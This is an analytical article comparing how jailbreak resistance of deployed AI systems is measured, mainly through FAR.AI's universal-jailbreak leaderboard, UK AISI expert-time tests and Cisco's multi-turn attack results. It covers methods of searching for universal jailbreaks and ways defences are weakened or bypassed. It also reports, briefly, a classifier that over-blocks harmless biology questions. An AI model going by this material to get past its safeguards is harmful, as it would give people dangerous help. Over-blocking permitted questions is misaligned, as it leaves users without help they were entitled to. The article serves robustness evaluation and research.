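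| Access tier | The tester's account at B has relaxed cybersecurity filters, so 30% of 250 cybersecurity attacks succeed | 10% | 15% |
| Account bans | A suspends the account after 400 attacks, and the tester counts the other 600 as failures | 4% | 10% |
| Data retention | A keeps copies of prompts, so the tester sends it only the 500 published attacks, of which 4% succeed | 4% | 10% |
| Filtered subjects | A filters biology and B filters fraud. Attacks succeed 2% of the time on a filtered subject and 18% on the other, and 700 of the requests are about biology | 6.8% | 13.2% |

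Some test designers deal with policy differences by choosing goals that no provider should allow. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, limited its 1,000 prompts to harms that most providers would agree a model should refuse. Its newer benchmark, *Fortress*, bases its prompts on US and international law instead.

Providers may disagree about how serious a failure is. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*) reporting universal jailbreaks that his team considered severe. One developer treated such a finding as a top priority, while another said fixing it was not on its roadmap.

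Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning setting reversed the order of two models in Cisco's test of 15 closed models. With reasoning off, which is the default, multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time, the highest rate in the test. With reasoning on, the rate fell by more than 40 points, to below 48%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 73%, so Grok was less resistant than Gemini with reasoning off and clearly more resistant with it on.

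Account bans may hinder testers more than attackers. Gleave considers bans a weak defence because resellers make new accounts cheap. A tester who stops at the first suspension could therefore credit a provider with a barrier that a determined attacker would easily get around.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), published by FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks four companies' flagship systems by how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak for them. The team tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their APIs. They used 360 harmful goals, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests whose content is harmful in itself, and half openly state a harmful purpose. When the team asked the systems to classify the goals, they nearly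 always answered "harmful" or blocked the question, so policy differences probably had little effect on the ranking.

The attacks combined 67 static techniques, most adapted from public sources. The team calls each combination a variant, and more than 100 million are possible. A program drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500 by hand. The team left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

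Trying 1,500 variants on every goal and system would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team searched in three stages, treating each combination of variant, system and subject separately. A variant first had to succeed on at least half of 8 goals, then on at least half of 24 new goals, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. A variant that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject. The first stage should reject few effective variants, since one that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing it.

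| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal for at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Both kinds did best on the same systems and subjects, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise mostly made attacks more effective where the systems were already weak.

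They also tested three older models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of expert variants that were universal for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four subjects stayed similar or rose.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

FAR.AI calculated the headline costs for Grok and Gemini by dividing the API fees for the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies fees of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278). The search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok, and Gemini's higher fees widened the difference in cost per jailbreak to a factor of 4.8. Fees depend on the provider's prices and on how much the model writes, so a provider could make its system look more secure by doubling its prices.

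Since an attacker may need only one jailbreak, Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

estimated cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

In this calculation, an attacker tests candidate variants in random order. Each candidate is first screened on 8 requests, and those that succeed on at least half are tested on 95 more, for a total of 103. If each attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of candidates pass the screening, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts and costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 20 is a universal jailbreak, finding one costs about $7. If many of the successful variants were near-duplicates, FAR.AI would apply a redundancy factor of 2, which raises the estimate to $14.

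The redundancy factor is debatable. In a random search, the expected wait for the first success depends on how many candidates work, regardless of how similar they are. The factor makes more sense as a correction for luck, because ten versions of one idea are weaker evidence that a system is vulnerable than ten separate ideas.

The two measures can identify different subjects as the weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that a universal jailbreak for cyber threats on Grok 4.5 cost $24, less than for any other subject. This figure is presumably a simple average. Under the second measure, the cost is $206, the highest of the four subjects on which Grok had universal jailbreaks. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on every subject, but the paper shows that no variant was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.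 The $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal for at least one subject.

FAR.AI says that the cost of breaking the systems varied more than a hundredfold, comparing Grok's $58 with a lower limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no successes to average. The limit uses the "rule of three". If something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. With no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants, up to 0.3% of all variants could still be universal. In a pool of 100 million, that would be 300,000 attacks. Timm and colleagues convert this rate into a cost of at least $14,200 per jailbreak.

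That conversion seems to make the strongest systems look too expensive to break. The limit is $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens candidates first, although screening cuts Grok 4.5's median estimate across the five subjects from $925 to $164. If nearly every candidate fails the screening, the published formula gives about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, which would reduce the limit to around $1,100. The systems would stay in the same order, but the results would then show only that the difference from Grok on this measure is at least about sevenfold. The true difference could be much larger.

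### Blocks, fallback and the judge

The leaderboard measures the whole deployed system, so a block counts as a failed attack, just like a refusal by the model. The paper doesn't mention fallback, which was probably off, as it is by default on Anthropic's API. Turning it on might not have changed the result much, because Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, also had no universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also doesn't report which filter settings it used for Gemini. If it kept Google's defaults, the adjustable filters were off, and a developer who turned them on might have a more resistant system than the one on the leaderboard.

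Timm and colleagues sent all 360 goals without a jailbreak and recorded how often each API blocked a request before the model answered. The table combines these block rates, averaged over the two kinds of goal, with the second cost measure for the two systems that had universal jailbreaks:

| Subject | Fable 5: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
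|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only subject on which all four APIs blocked most requests, and the only one on which no system had a universal jailbreak. A leaderboard covering only biology would have ranked the four equally. Filters were probably responsible for much of this resistance, although the companies may also have trained their models more thoroughly to refuse biology requests.

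Filters that act before the model answers don't explain every difference. On chemical threats, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked equally few plain requests, but only Gemini had universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have refused more of the attacks, or OpenAI may have had a filter that screened its output or recognised signs of a jailbreak.

Fable 5's 100% may include some refusals by the model, since Anthropic's launch classifiers didn't cover explosives and the stop code may not distinguish model refusals from classifier refusals.

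Without jailbreaks, the four systems differed little. In ten attempts at each of the 360 goals, Fable 5 never gave harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave it at least once for one goal, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15 goals.

The judge may also have affected the results. An attack counted as successful only if three automated scorers, all based on GPT-5.4-mini, agreed that the response complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those error rates, an attack that worked on about 98% of goals would have an expected measured success rate of 75%.

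For biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes and had no false positives. An attack that always worked would therefore score about 67% on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes, since ten expert variants passed for biology on Grok 4.3. Even so, these misses may partly explain the absence of universal jailbreaks on biology.

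It is unknown how often the judge misses successful jailbreaks of the strongest systems. The human-labelled sample included 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of them was a real success according to the final labels.

### What a minimum standard shows

FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, which makes failing more informative than passing. A system that fails can be broken with known techniques that some competitors' systems resist. This holds even if the 67 techniques are far from the best available, because better attacks would only make the system look worse.

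Passing means that none of 1,500 static variants was a universal jailbreak, but an adaptive attacker may still find one. In the podcast, Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, later tests by the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

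The ranking can change when attackers adapt. In Cisco's test, Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to single prompts. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, against which single prompts succeeded relatively often, was the most resistant to attacks over several turns. Those attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against Nova 2 Lite and 11% to 16% of the time against Claude.

The standard also doesn't count jailbreaks that work on only a few requests, so a system could have many of them and still pass. According to Willison, Anthropic described the cybersecurity jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

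Developers can also train against a published standard, but FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, which should make the standard harder to pass without a more general improvement.

FAR.AI sent its findings to the companies before publishing them. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks vary in severity. The objection is partly valid, because the judge did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Still, a test can show that a system fails a minimum standard without being comprehensive. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

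Rankings can also become outdated quickly. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), an index by the security vendor F5 Labs, likewise ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August 2026. Grok 4.7 High, a newer model from the same company as Grok 4.5, ranks third in F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

Researchers can also compare systems by how long experts need to break them. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

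The institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether they came from the same company, so the 40-fold rise can't be treated as a comparison within one model family. Much of it could be a difference between providers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that December, Davies (2025), who works on the institute's jailbreak tests, said that some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours, a tenfold difference between systems available at the same time.

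The expert also found and applied a public attack on the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. An attack can take minutes or hours depending on whether a public one happens to work, so a ratio based on one test of each system is very uncertain.

The institute credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies and to greater efforts by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its examples of such safeguards are OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before answering, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Deliberative alignment changes the model, the classifiers are filters, and a jailbreak fix can involve either. The institute doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the 40-fold rise.

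Differences in general ability probably explain little of the difference in models' resistance to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies describes the relationship as positive but weak compared with the effect of companies' investment in safeguards.

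Davies also compared subjects on one model. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Because the model is the same, the 30-fold difference must come mainly from how its training and filters treat each subject. A rival system that took one hour to jailbreak on every subject would rank behind this model on biology and ahead of it on everything else.

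Companies may defend biology better partly because, as Gleave points out, they started with it and safeguards take about a year to develop. The line between harmful and harmless requests is also clearer there than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary uses. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to defend without blocking legitimate work.

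UK AISI's interim findings on Fable 5 don't extend these results, because the institute said they weren't comparable with its tests of other safeguards.

### Success rate, cost and expert time

These measures can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 attacks on systems A and B. Every attack works on 5% of goals against system A. Only 10 attacks ever work against system B, but each of those works on 90% of goals. System B has the lower success rate, at 0.9% compared with 5% for system A. But an attacker trying these attacks in random order would find a universal jailbreak for system B after about 90 tries, while none of them is a universal jailbreak for system A.

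A success rate helps estimate how often a given mix of attacks produces harmful help. When an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, how hard it is to find the first one matters more. An automated search can be repeated on every system under the same rules, so it suits a leaderboard better than measuring how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak.

FAR.AI's cost measure counts only the API fees of an attacker who already has a toolkit and chooses attacks at random. A more skilled attacker might spend much less. At $200 an hour, for example, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested other systems, so the two figures don't conflict, but the cost of a random search isn't the lowest cost of breaking a system.

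Expert time reflects the creativity and adaptation that a static search leaves out, but it varies greatly with the expert. Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". An expert who has broken a system can't repeat the test without remembering the solution, and a second expert may be faster or slower. Davies also says his team's methods have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. If the testers were more skilled by the time they attacked the second system, the 40-fold rise understates how much harder it was to break.

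A better test would give several experts a fixed number of hours on each system, in random order, and record their fees and whether they succeeded. Experts who ran out of time would still provide information, because their time to success would be recorded as longer than the limit. But this test would be expensive, and the experts might reuse ideas from one system on the next.

### Ranking whole systems

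Deployed systems are usually the right thing to rank when choosing between providers, because customers and attackers with ordinary accounts always get the model with its filters. But attackers can switch providers, and FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole market therefore depends on the weakest capable system they can reach. Ranking deployed systems identifies that system even when the reason for its weakness is unknown.

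A ranking based on deployed systems scores providers the same way whether they rely on refusal training or filters. Outsiders can run the test without the providers' cooperation, so they can compare companies that would never give testers access to an unfiltered model.

Ranking systems on harmful requests alone rewards a provider for blocking more of everything. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when Anthropic's biology classifier still blocked nearly all biology questions. Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and found that it had passed his question to an Opus model. Scale AI's Fortress addresses this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reporting a score for each kind. FAR.AI's leaderboard has no score for harmless prompts, so readers can't tell how much the two leading systems' resistance reduces their usefulness.

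Readers also can't tell from a rank whether it results from training or filtering. Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier three weeks after FAR.AI's test. If the new classifier lets through attacks that the old one stopped, Fable 5's result on biology could change without any change to the model.

FAR.AI's block rates show that its test can reveal little about Fable 5's model. If all the recorded blocks came from filters, the model's own rate of harmful answers to the plain requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on chemical threats, the range is 0% to 1%, because the API blocked only 1% of requests and no answer counted as harmful. This assumes that no later filter replaced an answer and that the judge missed no harmful answers. FAR.AI publishes block rates only for plain requests, so readers can't calculate the same ranges for the jailbreak attempts that determined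 the ranking. The leaderboard would look the same even if Fable 5's model, without its filters, were the easiest of the four to jailbreak.
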